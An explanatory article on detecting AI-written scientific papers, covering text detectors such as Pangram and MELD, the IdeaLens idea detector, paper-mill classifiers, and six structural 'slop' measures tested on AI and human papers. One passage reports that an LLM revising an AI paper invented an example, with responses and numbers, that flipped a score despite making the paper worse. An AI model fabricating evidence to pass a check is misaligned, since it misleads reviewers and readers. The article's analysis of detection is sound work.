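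Newer versions of Pangram start from an LLM and also train on AI-edited text. Version 3.1 can process 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, at a time, according to its model card (the technical summary that Pangram publishes), so it divides a long paper into windows and labels each one. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) explains that version 4.1 labels text as human, mixed or AI, and that Pangram counts a text as AI-assisted only when the amount of editing passes a certain level. An author who lets an LLM fix a few commas should stay below that level. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the model card for 4.1 lists AI translations and reference sections as text the detector is not meant to judge, and includes a warning about errors in text extracted from PDFs. AI translations, reference sections and PDFs are all routine in scientific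 publishing, so a journal would have to remove the references and check the extracted text before trusting a score, and it would have no reliable score for an AI-translated paper.

AI-edited text is hard for any detector to identify because the LLM leaves no single style behind. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that some of the clearest signs of editing were individual words, which none of its 14 measures of style captured. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was nearly 21 times as frequent. A classifier that works on the raw text can pick up such words.

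### How MELD scores a paper

Li and colleagues published MELD's code and design, so readers can follow how it processes a paper step by step. MELD first cleans up the formatting by removing invisible characters and markup and replacing letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones.

The text then goes into Ettin-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters that Li and colleagues trained further for detection. Ettin-1B processes the whole passage at once and doesn't generate text. It represents each token as a list of 1,792 numbers that depend on the words on both sides, so "cell" gets different numbers in a paper on batteries and a paper on tumours. A small extra layer reduces each list to 48 numbers, which act as coordinates. Training places tokens from writing in similar styles close together in this 48-dimensional space.

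The space also contains 15 reference points, whose positions are learned in training. Eight represent human writing, six represent the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, and Qwen families of LLMs, and one represents all other LLMs. Human writing needs several reference points because people write in many styles. When Li and colleagues replaced the eight human points with one, the share of human texts in their calibration set that scored above zero, on the AI side, rose from 0.8% to 100%.

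MELD scores each token by its distance from these points:

token score for a family = squared distance to the nearest human anchor − squared distance to that family's centre.

If a token's squared distance is 9 from the nearest human anchor and 4 from the Claude centre, its score for Claude is 5, which counts towards AI authorship. If the squared distances are 2 and 8, the score is −6, which counts towards human authorship. The full formula also multiplies the distances by a learned constant and adds a small correction for each family. MELD limits every score to between −30 and 30 so that one extreme token can't determine the result. It then merges a token's seven family scores into one, which mostly reflects the highest.

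The score for the whole text is the average of the highest-scoring quarter of its tokens. In a 1,000-token text, that means the top 250. If all 1,000 were averaged, the low scores of human-written paragraphs would mask a few AI-written ones.

To set MELD's threshold, a user needs only human-written texts that resemble the ones to be checked, which is why Noichl used older philosophy papers. MELD can also convert its score to a number between 0 and 1, but Li and colleagues warn that this number isn't the probability that an LLM wrote the text, so 0.9 doesn't mean "90% likely to be AI".

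MELD's training texts include about 1.2 million pairs from arXiv, each a passage from before 2021 and an LLM's rewrite of it. The researchers replaced equations and citations with placeholders before the rewriting and restored them afterwards, so these match exactly. But the human passages still had the line breaks of their source files, and the density of line breaks alone was enough to tell the two versions apart in 93% of pairs, so the researchers had to standardise the layout. Pairing improves detection. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection fell from 98.3% to 94.6% when the researchers removed one member of each pair, but only to 96.7% when they removed about as much text and kept the remaining pairs whole.

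MELD's 99.7% detection rate, at a 1% false-positive rate, comes from a test on 31,448 AI texts and 7,862 human ones. Four chat models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, wrote the AI texts, and MELD had not been trained on text from any of them. All the texts were in English, and the AI texts had a target length of 180 to 500 words. Scientific abstracts were one of eight categories, alongside books, news, Reddit posts, recipes, reviews, Wikipedia-style articles and poetry, and the test included no full papers. The models wrote each AI text from a topic or a short opening, which is easier to detect than an author's own draft with AI edits.

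The team also ran a test closer to what a journal receives. Two DeepSeek models, from a family absent from MELD's training data, rewrote or generated passages for arXiv papers, and MELD caught 98% of these passages at the same false-positive rate. It did much worse on AI texts that human experts had edited, with an AUROC of 0.82.

### Why a detector needs enough text

In the capybara example, the word "distant" pointed to a human author, but the second LLM would itself choose that word one time in five. A single token is very weak evidence, so a detector becomes reliable only by averaging over many. Four times as much text would halve the random error in the average if the tokens' scores were independent. The scores of neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller, but Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars caught more AI text as passages got longer.

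Detectors are also more likely to mistake human writing for AI text when the sample is short. Li and colleagues set a threshold in advance for a 1% false-positive rate. The actual rate was 1.6% on their whole validation set, but 5.5% on texts of up to 192 words. Many abstracts are about that long, so it is safer to test the body of a paper as well.

Detectors that label one window of text at a time are more likely to raise at least one false flag in a longer paper. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written window in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a human-written paper with 12 windows has about a 1.2% chance of at least one false flag. The share of windows flagged is therefore a better measure than whether any window is flagged. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) takes this approach, classing a book as having substantial AI text only when Pangram flags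 more than a quarter of its windows.

### Why new LLMs cause trouble

A classifier learns the writing patterns of the LLMs in its training data, and a new LLM may write differently. What the classifier has learned still helps to some extent. MELD had no DeepSeek centre, but it detected DeepSeek's text and attributed most of it to GPT, presumably because the two have similar styles. But *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that the share of AI-rewritten abstracts that Pangram missed depended strongly on which LLM version had rewritten them. Paraphrasing is another known weakness of text detectors.

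Li and colleagues may have seen this happen on arXiv. In the cs.AI category, the share of paper sections that MELD flagged fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June. AI researchers probably did not stop using LLMs in those months, so the drop is poor evidence of a sharp fall in AI writing. A separate measure, of how far a text lies from all of MELD's reference points, changed over the same period, and the researchers suggest that the LLMs' writing style had changed.

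The remedy is to keep retraining the detector, so Pangram collects text from new LLMs as soon as they come out. MELD can also be updated without retraining. It takes about 64 documents from the new LLM, finds their average position in the 48-dimensional space, moves that point away from the nearest human anchor and adds it as a new centre. With either method, authors can use a new LLM before the detector is updated for it.

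Progress in LLMs may also help detection. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* used general LLMs instead of a specialised detector to judge who wrote a text. The LLMs almost never mistook human writing for AI. Across 61 models, accuracy was strongly correlated with general ability (0.94). If this trend continues, newer LLMs will be better at detecting AI text, although older detectors will find it harder to catch what they write.

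### Why the score says nothing about the science

The two passages in each of MELD's arXiv pairs have the same equations and citations and usually make the same argument, but one is labeled "human" and the other "AI". If the original contains a mistaken proof, the polished version will normally contain it too. The correctness of the science therefore can't help the classifier tell the passages apart, and training pushes it to ignore the content as far as possible. Pangram's mirrors match the topic and length of the original for the same reason. Probability methods don't check facts either, since they measure only how expected the words are.

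A text detector will probably give a low AI score to a fabricated study written by a person and a high one to a sound study rewritten by an LLM. Emi and Spero say that AI detection is no substitute for checking whether a text is true, and advise against using Pangram as the sole judge of academic integrity.

Higher detector scores can still go with lower quality across a large group of papers if weaker authors rely more on LLMs. Li and colleagues tested this on 19,064 submissions to the ICLR conference. Reviewers rated the submissions whose abstracts had the highest MELD scores lower, by about six or seven percentile points in 2024 and 2025. But acceptance rates were nearly flat across the lower nine-tenths of the scores. In 2025, ICLR accepted 39% of papers in the top tenth, compared with about 43% in the middle of the range. Rejecting the whole top tenth based on the score would have excluded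 hundreds of papers that ICLR's reviewers judged good enough to publish.

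## What does a detector built for scientific papers look for?

Text detectors don't assess the science, so some researchers have built detectors for scientific papers. These can check, for example, whether the text ever uses a results table and whether the cited studies are relevant to the argument. A new detector that made the news in November 2026 wasn't built specifically for scientific papers, although its intended users include publishers.

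### The detector reported in November 2026

*Helping AI text detectors keep up with changing conditions* (Zewe, 2026), published on 18 November by the news office of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a text detector meant to keep working as AI writing changes. Kevin Ren and Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech and Manish Raghavan of MIT built it for writing of any kind. Raghavan mentions scientific publishing and short-story competitions as places where people care a lot about who the author is. The team is due to present the work at the NeurIPS conference.

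New LLMs and "humanizers" (tools that rewrite AI text to look human) both cause a *distribution shift*, meaning that the texts a classifier judges no longer resemble its training texts. To adapt to a new LLM, MELD needs about 64 documents known to come from it. Ren, Garg and Raghavan instead use *test-time adaptation*, in which the detector adjusts its internal numbers as new texts arrive, without anyone labeling them as human or AI.

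Ali (2026), in *MIT, Cornell researchers develop AI text detector that works even after paraphrasing*, explains that the detector learns from unlabelled texts by analysing passages in groups. AI-written texts resemble one another, which the researchers call inference-time homogeneity, and the shared patterns are easier to spot across many texts than in one. Suppose a conference receives 200 abstracts in a day and 40 of them build up to their main result in the same unusual way. Any one of the 40 could be a person's own work, but 40 people are unlikely to have settled on the same pattern independently.

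Ali reports that the detector caught 93.3% of AI texts that humanizers had rewritten, against 27% for Pangram. It also caught 87% to 94% of texts from LLMs outside its training data. On human texts, its accuracy was steadier over a ten-year period than a conventional detector's, which fell from 85.9% to 73.4%. But it still wrongly flagged 10% to 14% of human texts. Noichl and unslop chose thresholds that flag at most 1% of older human papers, and a journal could hardly accept a rate ten times as high. If the detector had the same error rate in the humanizer test, part of its lead over Pangram would come from a looser threshold, since Pangram's makers report a false-positive rate far below 1%.

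Checking papers in groups suits a conference that receives thousands of papers for one deadline better than a small journal that receives three a week. It may also be riskier in science than elsewhere. Papers in the same field share stock phrases and a standard order of sections, so a batch of human-written papers could look suspiciously alike. A journal could test for this by running the detector on its own papers from before ChatGPT.

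### Judging the ideas instead of the words

Even a perfect text detector would establish only who wrote the words. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, point out that many new policies on AI depend on who came up with the ideas. Their detector, also called IdeaLens, first turns a document into an outline. Each item gives a passage's role and a short paraphrase of its content. For a chemistry paper, an item might be "limitation: the experiment used only one catalyst". This removes most of the original wording, so the detector has to rely on the document's arguments and their order.

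The team trained IdeaLens on outlines of a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI. Pangram's labels are based on wording, which the outlines hide, so IdeaLens could match the labels only by finding differences in the ideas. This works because the ideas and words in most documents come from the same source.

IdeaLens and Pangram 4 can disagree when a person plans a text and an LLM writes it, or the reverse. When LLMs wrote from human plans, the share of texts that IdeaLens flagged fell from 95% to 7% as the plans became more detailed, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92%. When LLMs wrote from AI-generated plans, IdeaLens flagged more than 96%. Of 50 stories that people wrote from AI-generated plans, IdeaLens flagged 68% and Pangram flagged 8%.

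A chemist who gives an LLM a table of results and detailed notes should therefore fare better with IdeaLens than with Pangram. But Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens for long-form writing in general. A research paper's outline is largely set by the conventions of its field, so it may give the detector less evidence. IdeaLens also assesses where an idea came from rather than its quality, and an AI's idea can be good.

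### Learning from papers that were already suspect

Before detectors of AI ideas existed, the Problematic Paper Screener was already searching papers for citations of retracted work, using its "Feet of Clay" detector. The Conversation reports that some users have built the screener into their editorial workflow to catch suspect papers early. If a paper relies on five retracted studies, an editor has good reason to ask whether its conclusions still hold, even if it is well written and entirely human work.

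In 2023, Heather Desaire and colleagues at the University of Kansas built an early specialised classifier to detect AI text in chemistry papers. According to Chemistry World, they trained it on 100 introductory passages from ten American Chemical Society journals and claimed that it was 98–100% effective at identifying papers written by LLMs.

Barnett and colleagues, writing in the medical journal *BMJ* in January 2026, tried to detect paper-mill articles instead. They took BERT, an older language model of the same general type as the one inside MELD, and trained it on paper-mill articles that journals had retracted. The model reached 91% accuracy, and it flagged more than 250,000 of 2.6 million cancer papers, or nearly one in ten. This model is almost certainly the screening tool in Lacsina's report.

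A flag from this model means that a paper resembles known paper-mill products. Mills reuse templates, changing the gene or the type of cancer from one paper to the next, so a strong resemblance is a good reason to ask for the raw data or check the images. But an honest laboratory that publishes many similar studies may write similarly. The training examples also come only from mills that were caught, so the model could miss a mill that uses a new template or has an LLM vary the old one.

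The 91% accuracy figure can't be used to work out how many of the flagged papers are genuine, because it combines two kinds of error: flagging genuine papers and missing paper-mill papers. If the model wrongly flagged 9% of genuine papers, it would flag 234,000 out of 2.6 million even if none came from a mill. If it wrongly flagged 3%, it would flag 78,000. A flag also doesn't show that an AI wrote the paper, since mills were operating long before ChatGPT.

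### Counting missing connections

Barnett's team trained its model on examples, without giving it a list of faults to look for. Oh and colleagues, at Seoul National University and the University of Minnesota, instead wrote down six faults they had noticed in AI-generated papers and made a rule for counting each one. They group the faults under Structure, Argument and Artifacts (figures, tables and examples).

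Their software works from a paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up file in which most computer scientists write. LaTeX labels every section, figure and citation and records the links between them, so a program can follow those links without understanding the science. The team also ran text detectors on the same papers for comparison, after removing the figures, tables and captions and replacing citations and cross-references with placeholders. The text detectors therefore lacked much of the evidence that the slop measures use.

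Many journals get a PDF, which doesn't label these things. Oh and colleagues had only PDFs for 229 of their 390 AI papers, so they rebuilt the LaTeX structure from those. For 18 other papers they had both versions, and the conversion recovered a median of 20 headings, compared with 21 in the source. That is a good result for headings, but it doesn't show how many cross-references survive. The human-written papers all came from original LaTeX files, so any cross-references lost in conversion would make only the AI papers look worse.

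Every measure uses the same formula:

score = units that show the fault / all units counted

In the paper's notation, the score of paper *p* on measure *j* is

*s*ⱼ(*p*) = (1 / |*U*ⱼ(*p*)|) × Σ *h*ⱼ(*u*),

where *U*ⱼ(*p*) is the set of units to count, |*U*ⱼ(*p*)| is how many there are, and *h*ⱼ(*u*) is 1 if unit *u* shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all the units in the set. Scores range from 0, if no unit shows the fault, to 1, if every unit does. The measures differ in what counts as a unit and what counts as a fault.

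### Pointers and repetition

The *cross-section references* measure looks at a paper's units, which are the sections in its body and every labelled figure, table, equation, algorithm and theorem. A unit counts as a fault if no other section refers to it, and the score is the fraction of units that are faults. For example, if a paper has five sections, four figures and three tables, and no other section refers to four of these 12 units, its score is 4/12, or 0.33.

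A table counts as a fault if no other section builds on it, even if its own section discusses it at length. An LLM can write a competent results section and then a competent conclusion that doesn't use those results. A researcher who spent three months producing a table will probably refer to it again in later sections. The team doesn't count pointers to the appendix or the "Section 2 reviews earlier work" roadmap at the end of many introductions, since neither shows that one section depends on another.

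A score of 0.33 would be excellent, because human papers accepted at leading venues average at least twice that. In one experiment, Oh and colleagues described the faults to an LLM and had it revise the AI papers. The LLM lowered their scores partly by adding cross-references, and in one conclusion it inserted references to three sections, three tables and two figures. After three rounds, the AI papers averaged 0.66 less than the matched human papers. No score can be below 0, so the human papers must average at least 0.66, which means that about two thirds or more of their units, on average, aren't mentioned elsewhere in the paper. An editor therefore needs to know what is normal in the field to interpret a score.

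*Macro redundancy* measures copying within a paper. It covers sentences of at least eight tokens in the abstract and body. A sentence counts as redundant if at least half of its tokens belong to eight-token runs that already appeared in an earlier section. For example, a 20-token sentence that repeats ten consecutive tokens from the abstract counts, because half of it is recycled. Repeated runs shorter than eight tokens are ignored.

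Methods, results and conclusions serve different purposes, so each should add something new. An LLM with little content to work from may instead restate the paper's contribution at the start of each section. The rule that checks for this repetition catches only near-verbatim restatements, so it misses paraphrases.

The published figures for this measure are hard to believe. The LLM's revisions brought the AI papers' average to 0.40 below the human average, so human papers must average at least 0.40. That would mean that two in five sentences in good human papers are at least half copied from earlier sections. Either the rule catches much more than its description suggests or the numbers are wrong. The team has released its code, so anyone considering the measure should first try it on a few familiar papers.

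### Claims and citations

*Argument graph* is the most elaborate of the six measures. Its units are the key claims in the introduction, which are sentences asserting that the new method is better, that earlier work had a limitation, or that the authors made a particular design choice. An LLM labels the introduction three times to find these sentences, and the measure uses the majority label.

A second LLM then looks for the sentence that best prepares the reader for each claim. For claim *i* and another sentence *j* in the introduction, it calculates

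support of *j* for *i* = average of [log *P*(token, given sentence *j* and the claim so far) − log *P*(token, given only the claim so far)],

taken over all the tokens in the claim except the first. This is the same kind of probability that perplexity uses. If sentence *j* makes the claim less surprising, the support is positive. The sentence with the highest value counts as the claim's support, and the claim is at fault if that sentence comes after it.

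Suppose the fifth sentence of an introduction is a claim. A language model gives its tokens an average log probability of −3.0 when the claim stands alone, −2.4 when the second sentence is placed before it, and −2.1 when the eighth sentence is placed before it instead. The eighth sentence raises the average more, so the detector treats it as the claim's support. Because this support comes after the claim in the introduction, the detector marks the claim as faulty.

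The idea is that an author who has thought a problem through leads the reader to the claim, whereas an LLM may just announce it. But many good writers state a claim first and then justify it, and this rule penalises them. In the invented example, the second sentence did prepare the reader, though less well than the eighth. A later sentence that merely repeats the claim would also score highly, because it makes the claim more predictable without supporting it. Of the six measures, this one is the worst at picking out AI papers.

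The test for *citation isolation* is simpler. The software checks each sentence in the introduction and related-work section that cites something. A sentence passes if it cites two works, names a second work in ordinary text, or links two works with a phrase from a fixed list. Otherwise it fails, even if it compares the cited work with the paper being checked. If a paper has fewer than eight citing sentences, the software marks the score as weak.

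One of the AI papers describes CALM as a system that speeds up text generation by stopping early at the level of single tokens. The description is informative, but it counts as a fault because it doesn't relate CALM to any other work. A revised version passes because it adds that another system, InfMem, learns when to stop at the level of larger chunks. A researcher who knows a field can usually say how two methods differ, but an LLM with a list of abstracts can summarise them one by one and produce a related-work section that reads like a catalogue.

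The rule is easy to satisfy without any such knowledge. A sentence such as "Many studies have examined this problem", followed by five citations, passes because it cites more than one work. Humans also write many isolated citations, which, by the same reasoning as before, must make up at least 41% of the citing sentences in an average human paper in the benchmark.

### Diagrams and examples

Most computer science papers that propose a method include a diagram of it. *Figure exposition* is a measure of how much that diagram contains besides the method itself. The units are six kinds of extra content:

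- a key to the notation
- a rival method shown for comparison
- details of the experiment, such as dataset names or results
- marks of approval or disapproval
- a box stating the paper's message
- numbered stages

A diagram gets a score of 0.5 if it has three of the six features. The diagram in one AI paper had labels such as "Stage 1: Rollout Generation" and a legend explaining what the orange and purple boxes meant.

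A good diagram shows how the parts of a method connect, and Oh and colleagues argue that unnecessary explanation gets in the way. Such explanation also suggests that the author is using the figure to repeat the text. Still, many readers like numbered stages and a colour key, and a careful designer may include both. The measure also depends on some fine judgments. An AI model transcribes the words in the figure, and fixed patterns identify five of the six kinds of content. For the sixth, one reader decided whether each number was an experimental setting or part of the method. The team classed 34 of the 80 figures that needed this decision as borderline.

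*Evidence gap* is scored once for the whole paper. It applies if the body contains a results table with at least two rows of data and four numbers. The paper scores 1 if it shows no concrete example of what the numbers summarise, and 0 if it shows at least one, even in the appendix. An example might be a question put to a model, with its answer, or a case where the method failed.

An accuracy figure such as 84% is easy to make up. Someone who ran the experiment has the individual cases and can usually show one, and a reader who sees a few can judge whether the test measured what the authors say it did. A paper with no examples may still be honest, since journals have page limits and medical data can be confidential.

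A single example is enough to change the score from 1 to 0, and the software doesn't check whether the example is real. When Oh and colleagues had an LLM repair one AI paper, it invented a physics question about a falling rubber ball, with responses and numbers. None of this appeared in the project's records. The paper's score fell from 1 to 0 even though the fabrication made the paper worse.

### How six scores become one

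The team averages the scores within each of the three groups, then averages the three results. An invented paper shows the arithmetic.

| Group | Measure | Units at fault | Score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Cross-section references | 4 of 12 sections, figures and tables | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Macro redundancy | 12 of 120 sentences | 0.10 | |
| Argument | Argument graph | 3 of 5 claims | 0.60 | 0.65 |
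| | Citation isolation | 14 of 20 citing sentences | 0.70 | |
| Artifacts | Figure exposition | 3 of 6 kinds of content | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| | Evidence gap | 1 of 1 paper | 1.00 | |

The combined score is the average of 0.22, 0.65 and 0.75, which is 0.54.

When all six measures apply, each has a weight of one sixth, but they don't move the score by similar amounts. Adding a single example to the invented paper would close the evidence gap and lower the score from 0.54 to 0.37. Finding a proper use elsewhere in the paper for all four neglected figures and tables would take more thought, but would lower the score only from 0.54 to 0.48.

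The average leaves out measures that don't apply, which happens often. Among 1,177 submissions to the ICLR conference that the team scored, evidence gap applied to 869 and figure exposition to 662. Leaving measures out can also have odd effects. Deleting the method diagram from the invented paper would leave evidence gap as the only measure in its group and raise the combined score from 0.54 to 0.62, even though the diagram had been counting against the paper. A philosophy paper with no diagram or results table would be scored only on Structure and Argument.

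The combined score weights its features equally, with no training on labelled papers. This makes the score easy to explain, and a new LLM with a different vocabulary should affect it less than it would affect a trained classifier. But equal weighting is probably not the best choice for finding AI papers, since counting cross-section references alone works better than the combined score.

Only argument graph and figure exposition need an AI model. The other four are counting rules, which an ordinary program can apply with the same result every time. The team used versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models that anyone can download, for the first two, so an editor could run the whole system on the journal's own computers without sending a confidential manuscript to an outside company.

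The software can also list each fault and its location, such as a table in the results section that the rest of the paper never mentions. An author can check this and either correct the paper or explain why the table doesn't need a mention. It's much harder to respond to a text detector's score of 0.97. According to Oh and colleagues, their findings concern a paper's reasoning and don't establish misconduct or the author's intent.

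## Do the signs of slop mark AI authorship, poor quality or both?

People also make the mistakes that Oh and colleagues count. A hurried doctoral student can leave a table undiscussed or list earlier studies one by one. A high slop score might therefore mean that an AI wrote the paper, that the paper is poor, or both. Oh and colleagues ran two relevant tests, one on matched pairs of AI and human papers and one on conference submissions with public review scores.

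### The 390 pairs

Their benchmark, SciSlopBench, contains 390 AI papers, each paired with a human-written paper. FARS, the automated research system, produced 143 of the AI papers. As Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *FARS*, the system ran for 417 hours and finished 166 papers on AI topics, at about $1,120 each. People suggested nine starting topics and didn't intervene after that.

The other 247 are submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 online conference that required an AI to be each paper's main author. Many of these papers had substantial human help. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), reports that authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at all four stages, from hypothesis to manuscript, in only 23% of submissions. In 57%, they credited it with at least half the work at every stage.

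A human paper had to meet four conditions to become a partner:

- Its authors first posted it on arXiv in 2024 or earlier, or submitted it to ICLR 2026 with no more than 5% AI text according to Pangram.
- A leading venue had accepted it for its main track.
- It made the same kind of contribution as the AI paper, such as a new method or a dataset.
- Its LaTeX source was usable and had at least 2,500 words in at least four sections.

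From the papers that qualified, an LLM picked the one with the closest research problem, starting with papers that the AI paper itself cites.

Some of the matches are loose. Leading AI conferences publish little astronomy or medicine, so the team relaxed the matching rules for 62 of the Agents4Science papers, and simply matched six of those to the accepted paper with the most similar title and abstract. Of the 247 papers, 196 have a partner on the same research problem. The date condition is also loose, because a paper from 2023 or 2024 may contain text generated by ChatGPT. Such text would make some human papers look more like AI papers, which probably makes the test slightly harder.

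### How often the scores picked the AI paper

The combined slop score correctly identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, the best of the text detectors tested. The team also tested two AI reviewers, LLM systems that rate a whole paper, assuming that the AI paper would get the lower rating.

| Method | Type | Pairwise accuracy | AI papers caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
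|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | Slop measure | 90.5% | 65% |
| **Combined slop score** | All six measures | 85.9% | 27% |
| Figure exposition | Slop measure | 80.9% | 36% |
| Citation isolation | Slop measure | 79.3% | 44% |
| Evidence gap | Slop measure | 76.4% | 0% |
| Macro redundancy | Slop measure | 72.3% | 47% |
| Binoculars | Text detector | 68.7% | 24% |
| CycleReviewer | AI reviewer | 68.5% | 5% |
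| DetectGPT | Text detector | 63.8% | 15% |
| AI Scientist reviewer | AI reviewer | 61.5% | 15% |
| Argument graph | Slop measure | 58.6% | 16% |

At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human papers, Oh and colleagues' combined score catches 27% of AI papers, or about 106 of 390, against 24%, or 93, for Binoculars. The 65% they highlight for their approach comes from cross-section references alone. An editor who adopted the combined score because of its 85.9% accuracy on pairs would miss nearly three in four AI papers.

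Both figures can be right, as two invented pairs of papers show. In the first, the human paper scores 0.50 and the AI paper 0.55. In the second, the human paper scores 0.30 and the AI paper 0.45. The score ranks both pairs correctly. But an editor needs a single threshold for all papers, and any threshold low enough to flag the AI paper at 0.45 also flags the human paper at 0.50.

Matching the topics matters little. The combined score's AUROC, which ignores the pairing, is 0.854, almost the same as its accuracy on pairs. But some good human papers get very high slop scores, so the combined score catches only 27% of AI papers at a 5% false-positive rate. With the same AUROC, it would catch about 44% if both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width.

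The evidence gap measure is probably part of the reason, because its all-or-nothing score heavily penalises human papers that lack an example. More than 5% of the human papers must lack one and score 1, so flagging every paper with that score would break the 5% limit. The measure therefore catches nothing in the table.

The baselines were also fairly weak. Binoculars caught almost none of the text from recent chat models in MELD's tests, and Oh and colleagues ran neither MELD nor Pangram on the pairs. Testing Pangram would have been unfair anyway, since they had used it to choose some of the human papers. The AI reviewers ran on models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so a frontier model might do much better.

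The 90.5% figure for cross-section references needs a further check because the AI papers average only 0.20 higher than the human papers on this measure, and losses in the PDF conversion could account for some of that difference. Repeating the test on the 161 AI papers with original LaTeX files would show how much of the result remains.

### Accepted papers on one side only

A bigger problem is that the human and AI papers in each pair differ in quality as well as authorship. A top venue had accepted every human paper, while the AI papers had not passed any similar review.

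Tang and colleagues recruited 55 volunteer researchers, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 AI-written FARS papers. The papers averaged 3.23 on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, far below the 6 that marks acceptance, and no reviewer gave any of them an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Presentation scored higher than contribution (2.46 against 2.00 out of 4), which fits the idea of slop as work that looks better than it is. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and could check them against the code and logs, which may have made them stricter than usual. However, they were told not to mark a paper down for being short.

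Agents4Science accepted 48 of its 253 complete submissions. Three LLMs scored all 253, and human experts assessed only the top 79. An automated check flagged about 56% of the submissions for having at least one reference that might not exist.

A program that could tell weak papers from strong ones but could not recognise AI writing would therefore do well on these pairs. Format may also help it, because Tang and colleagues designed FARS to write short papers about a single hypothesis, and a short paper has fewer places to refer back to a table.

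### Slop scores and ICLR ratings

To examine quality separately, Oh and colleagues calculated slop scores for 1,177 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, which have public ratings and decisions. They used the FARS pairs to fit a curve that converts a slop score into a probability that an AI wrote the paper, then applied it to the ICLR papers and adjusted for differences between years. The average probability was 26% for papers rated 2 and 12% for papers rated 9.

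These percentages express how closely a paper resembles the output of FARS. They aren't real probabilities of AI authorship, since many of the papers predate ChatGPT. They drop by 14 percentage points over seven rating points, or about two for each. An editor's hard cases are mostly papers that reviewers would rate 5 or 6, and a difference of two percentage points is far too small to sort those.

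Oh and colleagues also compared rejected papers with accepted ones. In each of the nine years, a randomly chosen rejected paper was more likely than not to have a higher slop score than a randomly chosen accepted one (an AUROC above 0.5). If slop scores were unrelated to decisions, the chance of this happening in all nine years would be about 1 in 512. Some relationship is therefore very likely, but this count doesn't show how strong it is, because it would be the same whether the AUROC was 0.55 or 0.80 every year. The team gives the yearly values only on a chart. The text detectors did worse than chance in most comparisons, with AUROCs below 0.5, so they tended to give accepted papers more AI-like scores than rejected ones.

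ICLR collects submissions in the autumn before each conference, so the papers for 2017 to 2023 came in before ChatGPT's release. Because people wrote them, AI authorship can't explain a high slop score among them. If the rejected papers still score higher than the accepted ones, the measures must be picking up something reviewers dislike. This comparison is the study's best evidence that slop scores are related to quality.

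The team measured each paper's arXiv source, which can be newer than the version the reviewers read. After a paper is accepted, researchers often post a version revised in response to the reviews, so acceptance may have caused some of the lower scores.

ICLR ratings are also a rough measure of quality. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper had a correlation of 0.27 in 2023 and 0.22 in 2025, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In its simulation of the 2025 conference, about 35% of accepted papers were outside the top 32% by quality. This random disagreement weakens any correlation with ratings, so slop may be more closely related to quality than the fall from 26% to 12% suggests.

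But reviewers also reward good presentation. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) compares reviewers of the same paper across 150,634 ICLR reviews. In 2024 and 2025, an extra point for presentation was associated with an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, roughly 40% of the increase associated with an extra point for contribution. An author who never refers back to a table might lose marks for presentation even if nothing is wrong with the science. However, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that overall ratings track contribution most closely, followed by soundness.

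Oh and colleagues addressed this with a second sample, 691 submissions to ICLR 2026, which have separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. Papers with more slop scored lower on all three and on the overall rating. But the same reviewer gives all the scores at once, so one bad impression can lower them all.

AI authorship and quality are again hard to separate in the 2026 sample, because the team deliberately included papers with a high share of AI text, most of which ICLR had rejected. Emi (2025) found in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that, among all of the roughly 19,000 submissions that year, those with more AI text got lower ratings. Li and colleagues also saw lower ratings for the papers that MELD scored highest. A measure that picked up only AI authorship would therefore also correlate with low ratings in this sample. The ratings also came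 partly from LLMs. Emi classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores.

### Is poor quality enough to explain the result?

Slop scores track quality at least weakly in the older ICLR papers, which were all written by people. Those papers can't show whether AI papers score higher than human papers of the same quality. They also add to the doubt about the pairs, because a score that tracks quality will also reflect the difference in quality between a FARS paper and the accepted human paper it is paired with.

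One comparison suggests that quality isn't the whole explanation. Half the papers in the FARS pairs are AI papers, so the curve that Oh and colleagues fitted to them must give an average probability of 50% across all the pairs, and more than 50% for the AI papers alone. Human ICLR submissions with a rating of 2 average only 26%, even though the FARS papers were rated slightly higher than 2 on average. The difference might come from AI authorship in general, or only from the short format and other traits of this one system.

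Separating authorship from quality takes four groups of papers.

| | Accepted | Rejected or poorly rated |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written** | The partners in all 390 pairs, and accepted ICLR papers | Rejected ICLR papers |
| **AI-generated** | 48 Agents4Science papers | 199 Agents4Science papers, and most FARS papers |

The paired test compares AI papers of all quality levels with accepted human papers. The ICLR test for 2017 to 2023 compares accepted and rejected human papers. Neither test compares AI and human papers of similar quality.

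Researchers could test this directly by asking reviewers to rate the quality of AI and human papers of similar length on the same problems, without telling them which are which. The researchers would then compare slop scores among papers with the same rating. The measures would be detecting authorship if the AI papers still scored higher, and poor work if the difference disappeared.

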